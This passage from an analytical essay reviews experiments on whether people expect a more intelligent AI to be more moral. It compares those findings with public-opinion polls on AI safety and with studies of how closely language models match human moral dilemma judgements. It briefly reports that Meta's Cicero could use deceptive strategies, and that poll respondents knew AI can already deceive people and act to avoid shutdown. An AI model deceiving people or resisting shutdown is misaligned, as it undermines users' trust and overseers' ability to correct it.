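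In Study 1b, by contrast, the pill raised Tom's morality rating by only 0.23 points, and the Bayes factor of 1.14 is very weak evidence of any change. The AI's rating rose nearly five times as much, even though participants thought Tom had gained more intelligence than the AI. The comparison with an average person gives much stronger evidence that Tom had improved (0.39 points, with a Bayes factor of 214), but the AI still gained more than twice as much.

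Only two of the five main studies found a larger effect for AI: Study 1b, and Study 2b for moral motivation. For moral competence, the effect differed between the two agents only in Study 2a, where intelligence raised Tom's rating more than the AI's. These results are too mixed to support the general statement in Myers and Everett's discussion that participants saw a stronger link between intelligence and morality for AI than for humans.

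In the two studies with a larger effect for AI, the same people rated the agent on 7-point scales before and after the change. In Study 3, participants rated the change directly on sliders, and the difference between Tom and the AI was not significant. The larger effect for AI in Study 1b therefore probably depends on where the ratings started, and the same may be true for motivation in Study 2b. Participants placed the unintelligent Tom's morality almost exactly in the middle of the scale and the unintelligent AI's well below it.

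The scale left room for a higher rating of Tom's morality. Other participants in Study 1b, who read that the pill had improved his morality instead, rated it at 6.14. But participants had little reason to think that a man of very low intelligence lacked morals in the first place.

Myers and Everett similarly suggest that people may see morality as natural and intuitive in humans, but as something an AI has to work out by computation. The ratings from the half of Study 1a in which participants read about an agent's morality fit this idea. Participants rated the immoral Tom as less intelligent than the immoral AI (3.81 against 4.69), but rated the highly moral versions almost the same (5.24 and 5.30). If people expect ordinary decency to come naturally to humans, they may take its absence as a sign that a man is lacking something, but not draw the same conclusion about an AI.

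### A halo effect

Myers and Everett conclude that a simple halo effect cannot be the only explanation for their results. With such an effect, reading that OmegaAI was brilliant would make it seem better in every respect, even those unrelated to intelligence. They think their results are too uneven for this. Morality had a larger effect on perceived intelligence than intelligence had on perceived morality, the effects differed between Tom and the AI, and intelligence raised moral competence more than moral motivation. They are probably right, but a halo could still account for much of the effect, because it is compatible with each of these patterns.

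Moral information may produce a stronger halo. Lee et al. (2021) describe an experiment in which participants read about a person's behaviour and then rated their overall impression of that person. The descriptions concerned morality, sociability or competence, and the researchers had matched them for how good or bad they seemed. Moral information changed the overall impression most. If a halo spreads from the overall impression to individual traits, learning that an agent has become more moral should raise people's other ratings of it more than learning that it has become more intelligent. For AI, however, the imbalance was clear on the main scales in only one experiment, Pilot D.

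The difference between Tom and the AI is weak evidence against a halo effect because the AI's ratings started lower. The difference between competence and motivation doesn't rule one out either. Participants may have raised the AI's competence rating because they reasoned that intelligence helps it learn moral norms, then rated its motives more generously because it had made a good impression. In that case, a halo effect would explain most of the increase in motivation ratings, and motivation is the part of the inference that matters most for safety.

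Ratings of danger are better evidence. In several experiments, participants rated the more intelligent AI as more dangerous, although they should have rated it as less dangerous if they saw it as better in every respect. Even this isn't conclusive, because someone can think well of a powerful system and still recognise that it could do more damage than a weak one.

To test for a halo directly, researchers need to measure traits that have no plausible link to the one they changed. Myers and Everett measured intelligence, morality, trustworthiness and danger, but no unrelated trait such as patience or a sense of humour. If participants had also rated the more intelligent OmegaAI as much funnier, a halo would be the obvious explanation. If they had rated it more moral but no funnier, a specific belief linking intelligence to morality would be more likely.

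Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, ran a test of this kind on judgements of people, but in the opposite direction, from morality to competence. In six studies with 1,567 participants, people who had cheated on a task, acted selfishly in an economic game or received low morality ratings from colleagues seemed less competent than others. A general halo would have lowered ratings of all positive traits by roughly the same amount, so Stellar and Willer checked whether immorality lowered ratings of competence more than ratings of other traits. They concluded that a halo did not fully explain their results.

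They found a more specific link in social intelligence, the ability to handle complicated social situations. An observer may take a cruel act as a sign that someone doesn't understand other people's feelings or foresee the damage to their own reputation. The person then seems socially unintelligent, and so less competent. In the last study, some participants also read that the immoral person was highly socially intelligent, and these participants no longer judged the person less competent for being immoral.

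The same link might work in the opposite direction for AI. Participants who read that OmegaAI had become superintelligent may have assumed that it understood people better, and that an agent that understands people treats them better. The intelligent psychopath is a counterexample to the second assumption. Myers and Everett did not ask participants how well OmegaAI understood people's feelings, so we can't tell from their data whether anyone reasoned this way.

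Stellar and Willer also found that people misjudge how they use moral information. In a pilot study, 82 per cent of 98 participants said that private misconduct such as shoplifting or adultery was irrelevant to how well a doctor, waiter or engineer did the job. Yet participants in the later studies judged wrongdoers less competent. Asking people why they think a smarter AI would be more moral might therefore not reveal what influenced their ratings. However, participants in Study 3 openly attributed a change in the AI's morals to its breakthrough, so people are sometimes aware of the inference and willing to acknowledge it.

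A good impression of one trait does not always carry over to another. Stellar and Willer cite research in which people judged someone who seemed cold to be more competent and someone who seemed warm to be less so. Many people likewise stereotype the rich as competent but cold. Stellar and Willer also discuss an "evil genius" hypothesis, that people might see wrongdoers as more capable because nothing distracts them from their goals. Their own results went the other way. Participants in the AI experiments could still have applied the familiar evil genius stereotype to a superintelligent AI, but on average they didn't.

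The evidence for a halo effect in judgements of machines is also inconsistent. Banks, in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, proposed that people who meet a humanoid robot for the first time make a single quick judgement of its mind, morality and trustworthiness. In the first of three studies, these ratings rose and fell together, as they would under a halo effect. But in the title, Banks calls the evidence mixed and the connection between the ratings unstable.

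An experiment with chatbots found even less support. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat with a bot about stress for about six minutes. Some talked to a warm bot that used emojis and expressed concern, and others to a formal, efficient bot meant to seem competent. The bot then advised some participants on a life-and-death moral dilemma and others on a less serious one.

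Participants' judgments depended more on whether the bot's style suited the situation than on the style alone. The warm bot seemed more caring and trustworthy in the less serious dilemmas. In the life-or-death ones, participants attributed more moral agency (making deliberate choices and being able to be held accountable for them) and more moral emotion, such as sympathy, to the competent bot, particularly when it recommended harming one person to save others. The competent style did not by itself make the bot seem more of a moral agent, nor did the warm style by itself make it seem more capable of moral emotion.

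Zhang and Zhao's result counts against a halo effect strong enough to make any competent machine seem moral. It is not a failed replication of Myers and Everett, because a businesslike tone is a weak sign of intelligence, so both bots may have seemed equally intelligent. Zhang and Zhao also measured whether people saw the bot as a moral agent, not whether they thought it was morally good.

### A belief about humans applied to AI

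People who have found that their more intelligent acquaintances are also more considerate might expect the same of machines. With no experience of superintelligent machines, they may base their expectations on humans, the most intelligent agents they know. The best evidence for this explanation is Study 1a, where participants made much the same inference about Tom as about OmegaAI.

Study 1b counts against this explanation. If participants were only applying a belief about humans, the effect should have been at least as large for Tom as for the AI, but on the main scale it is doubtful that there was any effect for Tom. A more complicated version of the explanation could account for this result. People may believe that morality requires a minimum level of understanding, which they assume nearly all humans have. That belief would greatly affect how they judge a very simple AI but barely affect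 how they judge Tom.

Another result from Study 1b probably doesn't contradict the explanation, although it seems to. Before the pill, the correlation between ratings of Tom's intelligence and morality was -0.24, which Myers and Everett take to mean that people expected a more intelligent human to be less moral. But they had combined participants who read that Tom had very low intelligence with others who read that he had very low morality. The first group rated his intelligence low and his morality middling, and the second did the reverse. Combining these groups produces a negative correlation even if, within each group, the people who thought Tom more intelligent also thought him more moral.

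The correlations within the groups were not reported, but estimates from the published averages and standard deviations suggest that people who saw either agent as more intelligent also tended to see it as more moral. The estimated correlation is about 0.28 for Tom. It is also about 0.28 for OmegaAI before its breakthrough, although the published correlation for the combined groups is only 0.09.

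Research on enhanced humans points in a different direction. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) studied reactions to brain implants that improve memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. Participants generally approved of implants that treated an ailment or raised someone to the best normal human performance, but were more opposed to implants that gave superhuman abilities. Myers and Everett describe the study as linking superhuman cognitive ability with being seen as immoral and less than fully human.

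The two sets of results conflict less than this description implies. Koverola and colleagues measured moral reactions, such as whether people approved of an implant, thought it fair, or dehumanised the person who had it, whereas Myers and Everett asked about the agent's own morals. Someone can think an implant is unfair, as many people think doping in sport is, without expecting the person who has it to treat others badly.

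Myers and Everett suggest that enhancing a human offends people's sense of what is pure and natural, and that this concern doesn't apply to AI because it is already artificial. The concern should apply to Tom, whose superhuman intelligence came from a pill, which could help explain why the pill raised his morality rating so little in Study 1b. But in Study 2b, which also used a pill, intelligence raised his moral motivation by almost the same amount as in Study 2a, where he was just a very intelligent man. Participants may have disliked the pill less than they would have disliked an implant. Because Tom started with very low intelligence, they may also have seen the pill partly as a treatment, the kind of intervention Koverola's participants approved of.

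Studies of other non-human agents would test the explanation better. Myers and Everett propose asking about animals or hypothetical aliens. If people expected a more intelligent octopus or alien to be more moral too, they would be applying a general belief about intelligence. If they expected this only of agents that resemble humans, that would suggest they were relying on their beliefs about people.

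### Trust in developers

Participants may also have been thinking about the people who build AI. Someone who assumes that developers made OmegaAI to help people could expect a more advanced version to help them better. That expectation would be based on the developers' intentions and safety work, not on intelligence itself.

Myers and Everett object that participants also made the inference about Tom, who had no designer unless participants had God or evolution in mind. They add that in the stories, the AI improved because of a specific breakthrough in machine learning that increased its intelligence, not because of its developers' values.

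Neither objection is decisive. People could have one reason for expecting an intelligent man to be moral and a different reason for expecting it of an AI. And developers make machine-learning breakthroughs. In Study 3, participants judged how each trait had changed as a result of the "breakthrough". A participant who imagined a capable, responsible team could have assumed that the breakthrough included better safety training, and moved the motivation slider for that reason.

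In Study 2b, moral motivation rose more for the AI than for Tom. This fits the explanation fairly well, because developers choose an AI's aims and nobody chose Tom's. But different starting points for the AI and Tom could produce the same pattern.

The experiments can't show whether trust in developers explains the inference, because no participants read anything about how OmegaAI was trained. A follow-up could tell one group that the developers had tested the system carefully for years, another that they had skipped safety testing to beat a competitor, and a third nothing. If trust in developers explains the inference, intelligence should raise morality ratings much less in the group that reads about skipped testing. Participants' views of the fictitious system Rho changed slightly when McKee and colleagues told them what it was rewarded for, so people might well take such details into account.

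People who expect an AI to behave well because they trust its developers may be too trusting, but they would have a reason to change their minds if they learned that a company had neglected safety. That news would give no such reason to people who believe that intelligence makes an AI moral.

### What participants meant by "moral"

Part of the effect may come from the ambiguity of the word "moral". Calling an agent moral can mean that it is good or that it is capable of doing right or wrong. An adult murderer is moral in the second sense, but a rock isn't. The morality question in Studies 1a and 1b did not specify which sense was meant.

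Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured moral agency in the second sense. They asked 975 Americans to each rate 13 of 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and objects. To measure moral agency, they asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. They also measured mental agency, which covered self-control and the ability to plan and work towards goals, so it is close to instrumental rationality.

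Participants rated moral agency from 0 to 100 and gave an adult human 94. Tesla's self-driving car scored 55, the highest of the 14 AI systems and about level with a chimpanzee. Participants weren't rating goodness, since they scored a corporation above the chimpanzee and all the AI systems. The car probably scored highly because it can easily kill someone.

AI systems that seemed better at planning and self-control also tended to score higher for moral agency, although the relationship was weaker than for the other entities. One exception was Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, which had the highest score of any AI for mental agency but a relatively low one for moral agency. Participants had read that it could use deceptive strategies, which shows that a high score for planning has little to do with honesty.

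If participants in Studies 1a and 1b took "moral" in this sense, some of the increase in OmegaAI's ratings reflects a belief that it had become answerable for its actions, not that it would act better. This would help explain why ratings rose so much when the AI started with very low intelligence. But it can't explain why participants in the later experiments also expected a smarter AI to be more concerned about avoiding harm and more motivated to help, since being responsible for its actions doesn't in itself make an agent more helpful.

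### Limits of the experiments

All nine experiments used British volunteers from one website. People in other countries might give similar average ratings for different reasons. Where people distrust technology companies, for example, trust in developers could hardly produce the effect, but a belief about humans still could. The Chinese and American studies don't resolve this, because neither varied an AI's intelligence and then asked people how moral it was.

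The descriptions were short and fictional, and gave participants little to judge by except the agent's intelligence. In Study 1a, Myers and Everett also drew attention to intelligence after describing the test results, by asking participants to answer "given" OmegaAI's high intelligence, or Tom's. This wording encourages people to base every answer on intelligence, including answers about morality, and using separate groups doesn't remove the hint.

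The before-and-after experiments are more open to demand effects, but Tom's ratings suggest these were not overwhelming. When the same people rated him twice, his morality rating rose by less than the difference between separate groups. If participants had mainly been trying to please the researchers, the before-and-after rise should have been larger than that difference.

None of the five main studies had a neutral condition in which participants rated an AI without learning how intelligent it was. Study 1a compared very low intelligence with extremely high intelligence, so the difference could have arisen because high intelligence makes an AI seem better, because low intelligence makes it seem worse, or both. Only the first effect would lead people to expect too much of future systems. Pilot C comes closest to having a neutral condition because its AI started at the level of ChatGPT, and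 the increase was much smaller in that study.

Reading about an AI is also different from using one. People who talk to a chatbot can see how it responds to a rude question or a request for help, and may rely on that more than on what experts say about its intelligence. Myers and Everett suggest having participants receive advice from an AI or watch it play trust games, in which one player decides whether to rely on another's honesty. Such studies could show whether people still expect a smarter AI to be more moral when they can judge its behaviour for themselves.

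The experiments also varied intelligence and morality separately, so no participant read about an AI that was both highly intelligent and known to be immoral. Study 1a only hints at how people would react to one. Describing the AI as highly moral instead of immoral changed its morality rating by 3.10 points, more than three times the effect of intelligence. People with direct evidence about an AI's morals might therefore pay little attention to its intelligence.

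Myers and Everett propose a study with four versions of the agent, combining high or low intelligence with high or low morality. It could show whether people think intelligence is necessary for morality but not sufficient. If they do, they should doubt that a very unintelligent AI could be moral, even when experts vouch for it, but readily accept that a superintelligent one could be immoral. This is a much weaker assumption than that intelligence brings good values. If participants instead rated the intelligent but immoral AI as more moral than the unintelligent but immoral one, they would still be inferring morality from intelligence despite direct evidence against it.

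## Whether people expect smarter AI to be safer

Opinion polls seem to contradict the experiments. Participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral and to have better motives. But when YouGov polled 2,082 British adults in December 2023, 42 per cent expected an AI more capable than even the smartest humans to treat people poorly, and only 15 per cent expected it to treat them well. Nationality and date can't explain the difference, because Myers and Everett also questioned British people in 2023.

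Safety differs from morality, however, because how dangerous an agent is depends on what it can do as well as what it wants. A well-meaning lorry driver, for example, can do more damage than a spiteful cyclist. Someone could therefore expect a smarter AI to have better intentions and still be more afraid of it.

### Polls about smarter-than-human AI

In the same survey, YouGov asked how comfortable people were with AI at three levels of intelligence. For an AI less intelligent than the average person, 47 per cent were comfortable and 38 per cent uncomfortable. For human-level AI, 37 per cent were comfortable and 50 per cent uncomfortable, and for an AI more intelligent than the average person, 26 per cent were comfortable and 60 per cent uncomfortable. People were therefore less comfortable with more intelligent AI, even though participants in the experiments rated it as more moral.

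But people can be uncomfortable with an AI without thinking it immoral. In the survey, 57 per cent thought human-level AI would be bad for workers, and even a perfectly ethical machine could take someone's job.

The question about how a superintelligent AI would treat people is closer to a question about morality, but the answers may partly reflect pessimism about how anyone would behave, human or AI. YouGov also asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human. Half of the respondents said poorly and 15 per cent said well, so they were at least as pessimistic about humans as about superintelligent AI.

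YouGov does not appear to have repeated these questions, but later surveys asked whether anyone should build such systems at all. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60 per cent favoured banning smarter-than-human AI, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, which summarises a February 2025 TIME report. In the same poll, 87 per cent wanted laws requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them.

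Americans gave similar answers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 per cent of adults supported such a ban in 2023. People had become more opposed to building AI with apparent mental abilities since the first survey in late 2021. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so this was a little like a real-life augmentation experiment in which AI became much more capable and people grew warier of it. But news coverage also changed. In March 2023, for example, well-known academics and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

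A more recent poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), asked 2,000 American adults about expert-level AI, defined as performing as well as skilled humans, and superhuman AI, defined as far exceeding the best of them. For expert-level AI, 56 per cent said that it should never be developed, or only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. For superhuman AI, 64 per cent said the same. The Future of Life Institute, which published the results, campaigns for limits on powerful AI, but the results are close to those of the other surveys.

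About half of the respondents to this poll thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. These people evidently don't expect intelligence to make safeguards unnecessary. Sixty-four per cent of respondents said the risk of expert-level systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop them.

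The poll gives little evidence that people expect a smarter AI to be moral because they trust its developers. Half of the respondents expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. In the later British poll, only 9 per cent trusted technology companies' chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation. People who distrust executives may still think that engineers build AI for good purposes, but such widespread distrust makes it less likely that people expect smarter AI to be moral mainly because they trust developers.

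Bryson Gillette's respondents were more worried if they knew more about AI. The pollsters scored them on how well they recognised what current systems can do. Among those with high scores, 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. Myers and Everett found that familiarity with AI made little difference to ratings of morality and intelligence, but they didn't test whether it affected ratings of danger. Bryson Gillette's respondents also scored higher if they knew that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Knowing this is an obvious reason to worry, so the result doesn't show that technical knowledge in general makes people more afraid.

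Surveys in spring 2026 suggest that people are still wary of AI in general. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". A British survey for King's College London in April found that the public was more negative than positive about AI, though many people were undecided. Neither result is about whether a more intelligent system would be more moral.

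### Views of today's AI

People also doubt that current systems have much moral understanding. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. In the survey, 20.2 per cent agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, can distinguish right from wrong, 55.6 per cent disagreed, and the rest neither agreed nor disagreed.

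The question is about moral competence rather than moral motivation. Respondents were also sceptical about abilities unrelated to morality. Only 25.6 per cent thought that generative AI can tell true from false, and 22.3 per cent thought it can make the right decisions without human supervision. Many may simply regard AI as unreliable, and more than half said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

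Answers were slightly more favourable on the survey item closest to goodwill, with 28.9 per cent of respondents agreeing that developers design generative AI with the public's best interest in mind and 41.6 per cent disagreeing. But this item is about the purpose of the systems rather than any motives of their own.

People may rate AI's moral abilities low without disliking its moral judgements. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 286 Americans compared ten pairs of short passages, each pair about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage in each pair and the language model GPT-4 the other. Participants did not know this at first, and only seven guessed that some passages came from a non-human source.

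For each pair, participants chose the passage whose author seemed more intelligent, more virtuous and so on, or said they had no preference. Scores run from -10, for someone who chose GPT-4 every time, to 10, for someone who chose the student every time. The average was -2.96 for intelligence, -1.54 for trustworthiness, -1.17 for virtue and -0.10 for compassion. On average, participants thought GPT-4's answers came from a clearly more intelligent and somewhat more virtuous author, but not a more compassionate one.

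This was a fairly demanding comparison because the researchers had picked the best passages from 68 students. But the students were writing for a class exercise, and writing a good paragraph is not the same as behaving well. Participants also assumed they were judging human authors, so their answers don't show what they think of machines.

The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80 per cent of participants identified the computer's passage more than half the time. After that, participants answered whether a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence, and the average was 2.62 out of 5. The same people had preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning when they didn't know its source, so their scepticism seems to come more from their beliefs about computers than from the quality of its passages.

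### Trust and danger in the nine experiments

Myers and Everett measured trust and danger in all nine experiments, so their results can be compared more directly with the polls. The table gives average ratings of the less intelligent AI, then the more intelligent one. For Study 3, it gives the average expected changes on the sliders. A negative d means the rating fell.

| Experiment | Trust (1 to 7) | Cohen's d | Danger (1 to 7) | Cohen's d |
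|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 3.26, 3.80 | 0.40 | 4.05, 5.08 | 0.70 |
| Pilot B | 3.10, 4.63 | 1.13 | 4.39, 4.07 | -0.22 |
| Pilot C | 3.82, 3.64 | -0.16 | 4.06, 4.89 | 0.80 |
| Pilot D | 2.96, 3.37 | 0.37 | 3.92, 4.81 | 0.68 |
| Study 1a | 2.70, 4.29 | 1.16 | 4.38, 4.39 | 0.00 |
| Study 1b | 2.49, 4.29 | 1.02 | 4.49, 4.51 | 0.01 |
| Study 2a | 2.51, 4.48 | 1.32 | 4.60, 4.49 | -0.08 |
| Study 2b | 2.48, 4.52 | 1.05 | 4.68, 4.31 | -0.17 |
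| Study 3 | +18.05 | 0.78 | +12.80 | 0.46 |

No experiment provides good evidence that people expect greater intelligence to make an AI less dangerous. In Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3, participants clearly saw the more intelligent AI as more dangerous. In Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, intelligence made no difference to perceived danger, with Bayes factors of between 5 and 12 in favour of no change. Perceived danger fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b, but the evidence is weak because the Bayes factors were about 1.

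The results may be mixed partly because people also see stupid machines as dangerous. In Pilot B and Studies 1a to 2b, the less intelligent AI either had failed at vaccine design or had "very low" intelligence, and participants rated its danger between 4.38 and 4.68. In Pilots A, C and D, where the less intelligent AI was roughly comparable to existing systems, the ratings were between 3.92 and 4.06. A more intelligent AI that invents proteins may make fewer harmful mistakes but be more able to cause harm on purpose or in pursuit of some other goal, and the two effects could cancel out.

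This can explain only part of the pattern, because participants also gave the more intelligent AI higher danger ratings in Pilots A, C and D than in the other experiments with 7-point ratings. The wording of the question may also have mattered, since the pilots asked whether the AI was likely to "present a danger to us", whereas the later studies asked whether it "would be dangerous".

Studies 2b and 3 show how much the form of the question can matter. Participants in both read much the same story, in which an AI of very low intelligence became superintelligent. In Study 2b, they rated its danger before and after the breakthrough, and the average fell slightly. Participants in Study 3 instead rated how the breakthrough had changed its danger, and the average answer was an increase of 12.80. Asking directly about the change may prompt people to think about what a superintelligence could do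 to them. Answers in Study 3 varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.69. If they followed a bell curve, about a third of participants expected the AI to become less dangerous or stay the same.

Trust rose in eight of the nine experiments, and it rose most on the 7-point scale in the four that began with an AI of very low intelligence. This makes sense because trusting a machine involves relying on it to work. Myers and Everett cite research by Claessens and Everett in which people's trust in 20 AI systems depended on both how well they thought each system performed and how ethical they thought it was. A participant could therefore trust the more intelligent OmegaAI more because they expected it to give fewer wrong answers, without thinking any better of its motives.

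The exception is Pilot C, where trust fell from 3.82 to 3.64. Myers and Everett write in the article that higher intelligence increased trust "across all studies", but their supplement reports this fall. The evidence for the fall is weak (p = .028, Bayes factor 0.88), so trust may have stayed the same. Still, there is no sign of a rise in Pilot C, which started with a system like ChatGPT. For people who already use a reasonably capable chatbot, news of a further breakthrough may increase fear a lot without increasing trust.

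Trust and perceived danger can also rise together, as they did in Pilots A and D and in Study 3. Some questionnaires score them as opposites. Myers and Everett cite a widely used scale of trust in automation that counts an expectation of harm as a lack of trust. On such a scale, someone who came to see an AI as both more reliable and more dangerous could get the same score as before.

### Fear of intelligent people

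Participants also tended to see Tom, the human character, as more dangerous when he was more intelligent. His danger rating rose from 3.34 to 3.98 in Study 1b and from 3.33 to 3.87 in Study 2b, and the increase on the sliders in Study 3 was small, at 4.23. The evidence for a rise in Study 2a, from 3.65 to 4.10, is weaker.

None of Myers and Everett's studies shows that intelligence made the human seem less dangerous. In Study 1a, the average danger rating was 3.18 for the unintelligent human, Tom, and 3.40 for the intelligent one, and the Bayes factor of 0.29 favours no difference between them. Myers and Everett nevertheless write that intelligence reduced the perceived danger of the human in that study, and their discussion says that higher intelligence "reduced fear only of humans, not AI".

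The mistake may come from a statistical test that compared all the groups in Study 1a at once and showed that the effects of intelligence and morality differed between Tom and the AI. Morality had a very large effect on Tom's danger rating, which was 4.54 when he was immoral and 1.98 when he was highly moral, so the test could give a significant result even if intelligence did not make him seem safer.

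The corrected results fit the polls better, since they suggest that people are wary of added intelligence in humans as well as machines. But the fear is probably stronger for AI, because participants in Study 3 expected the AI's danger to increase about three times as much as Tom's.

### How expected motives affect trust and fear

Myers and Everett propose that greater intelligence makes an AI more frightening because it is more capable, but also less frightening because people expect it to have better motives. Whether people see a smarter AI as more dangerous overall depends on which effect is larger.

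The main evidence comes from Study 3, where Myers and Everett used regression to estimate how expected changes in the agent's moral competence and moral motivation related to expected changes in trust and danger. Among participants who expected the same change in competence, each extra point of expected motivation went with 0.66 points more expected trust and 0.36 points less expected danger.

In this model, competence had no clear connection with danger, but each extra point of competence went with slightly less trust (0.22 points). This could happen if two participants expected the same small improvement in OmegaAI's motives, but one expected it to understand morality much better. That participant would be imagining something closer to the intelligent psychopath, and would have reason to trust it less.

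When Myers and Everett entered competence on its own, however, it predicted more trust in the AI. They think this is because people who expect better understanding usually expect better motives too, and trust the AI because of those motives. This is plausible, but answers given by the same people at the same time can't establish it. Someone who likes AI may rate it higher on trust and motivation and lower on danger without basing one rating on another. The estimates for competence and trust (p = .035) and for motivation and danger (p = .038) are also only just significant.

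The estimate for danger can still give a rough idea of how much the expected improvement in motives might offset fear. In Study 3, participants expected the AI's motivation to improve by 14.19 points. Multiplying this by 0.36 gives a reduction in perceived danger of about 5 points. Perceived danger rose by 12.80 points, so it would have risen by about 18 if participants had expected no improvement in motives. On these figures, the expected improvement offset a little over a quarter of the rise. The true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost 0 to about 10 points, and the calculation assumes that expecting better motives causes people to worry less.

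Four experiments tested that assumption more directly by telling participants that the AI had become more moral, and the results were mixed. Perceived danger fell from 4.69 to 4.01 in Study 1a and from 5.39 to 4.11 in Study 1b. It did not fall in Pilots C and D, even though participants in Pilot C read that the AI was "rapidly becoming super moral". The highly moral AI's final danger rating was between 4.01 and 4.12 in all four experiments.

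The difference again comes from the baseline. Studies 1a and 1b compared the moral AI with one of very low morality, which participants found especially threatening. Pilot C compared it with a system like ChatGPT, whose danger rating was already 4.10. People seem to fear an AI more if they know it is immoral, but assuring them that an ordinary AI has become very moral does little to calm them. The same assurance about a human works much better. In Study 1a, the highly moral Tom's danger rating was only 1.98.

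Myers and Everett suggest that expecting smarter AI to have better motives could "partially buffer" people's sense of threat, and Study 3 is compatible with that. But in Pilots C and D, directly stating that an AI had become extremely moral did not reduce fear, so a smaller improvement that people only infer from its intelligence may not reduce fear much either. This makes it harder to argue that expecting better motives leads people to underestimate the danger of AI.

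### How the experiments and polls fit together

Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing how moral people expect an AI to be with whether they expect a smarter AI to be more moral. OmegaAI's average morality rating stayed low even when it rose, so someone could raise their rating and still tell YouGov that a superintelligent AI would treat people poorly. Similarly, people in the Wisconsin survey could doubt that today's AI knows right from wrong and still expect a smarter one to know it better.

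Greater capability, rather than this, probably explains why comfort fell with each step up in intelligence in the YouGov survey. In Pilot C, the average morality rating rose by 0.24 points and the danger rating by 0.83. If people judge their comfort mainly by how dangerous they think the AI is, the survey and the experiment agree.

The same people may not hold both beliefs. Some participants in Pilot C might have raised the morality rating while others raised the danger rating, which would produce the same averages. Myers and Everett do not report how many participants raised both, but anyone could count them in the public data.

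The findings on motives are hard to reconcile. In Studies 2a and 2b, participants thought a highly intelligent AI would be about as well disposed towards others as the average person, or slightly better. But in the poll, nearly three times as many people expected poor treatment as good treatment. Perhaps people have a low opinion of the average person's motives, since YouGov's respondents doubted that humans would treat a thinking AI well.

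The samples differed too. YouGov weighted its answers to represent British adults, while Myers and Everett recruited paid volunteers, who may be more comfortable with technology. A short question about superintelligence may also make people think of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as YouGov suggests, whereas participants in the experiments were asked to consider harm, help and fairness separately. Pollsters could find out which of these differences matters by asking a representative sample how both today's AI and a superintelligent one would treat people, and how dangerous each would be.

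Large majorities already want AI safety laws, and nearly three-quarters of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. These polls offer some reassurance about Myers and Everett's worry that people who expect intelligence to make AI moral will demand less safety work. Demand might be even higher if nobody expected this, but no survey has yet asked the same people about both the expectation and their support for safety work.

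## Whether more capable AI systems behave better in practice

Expecting smarter AI to be more moral could be a fair rule of thumb for today's systems, even if intelligence doesn't guarantee morality. Myers and Everett accept that more capable language models currently tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. The two studies they cite are about how models answer questions. The evidence is more mixed on what models do when people give them tasks and tools.

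### Larger models and human verdicts on dilemmas

Both studies use the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable fatal accident. The scenarios varied nine features, including how many people were on each side, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. Researchers calculate how much each feature changes the probability of being spared. In the human participants' decisions, being young instead of elderly raised that probability by about 50 percentage points.

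The same calculation for a language model gives another nine numbers, and the researchers measure how far these are from the human ones:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Each m is the weight the model gives to one feature, and each h is the weight people give to it. A model that weighed every feature exactly as the average participant did would score 0.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models, but could compare sizes only for those whose developers publish the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. Among these, larger models made moral judgments closer to people's, with a correlation of -0.54 between size and distance from human judgments. Versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while those with 1 to 3 billion had distances of 1.2 to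 1.5.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 versions of models with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The correlation between size and distance was stronger, at -0.73, and size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. But distance fell slowly as size increased. It was roughly proportional to size to the power of -0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 per cent closer to people. By that formula, halving the distance would take about a thousandfold increase in size.

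Neither study measured intelligence directly. The number of parameters is a rough proxy, and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of it for the GPT and Claude models. Newer versions of a model are usually more capable than older ones of the same size, but they were not consistently closer to human judgements. The distance from human judgements rose from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1 of Llama's 8-billion-parameter model. It was 0.9 to 1.0 for most versions of GPT-4o, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for the older GPT-4. Takemoto also found that release date made no difference after he allowed for size, but 95 per cent of his models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

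Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people than other models of similar size, which is better evidence that ability itself helps. Takemoto's estimates imply that their distance from people was about 30 per cent shorter at 1 billion parameters and about 9 per cent shorter at 100 billion.

### What agreement with people measures

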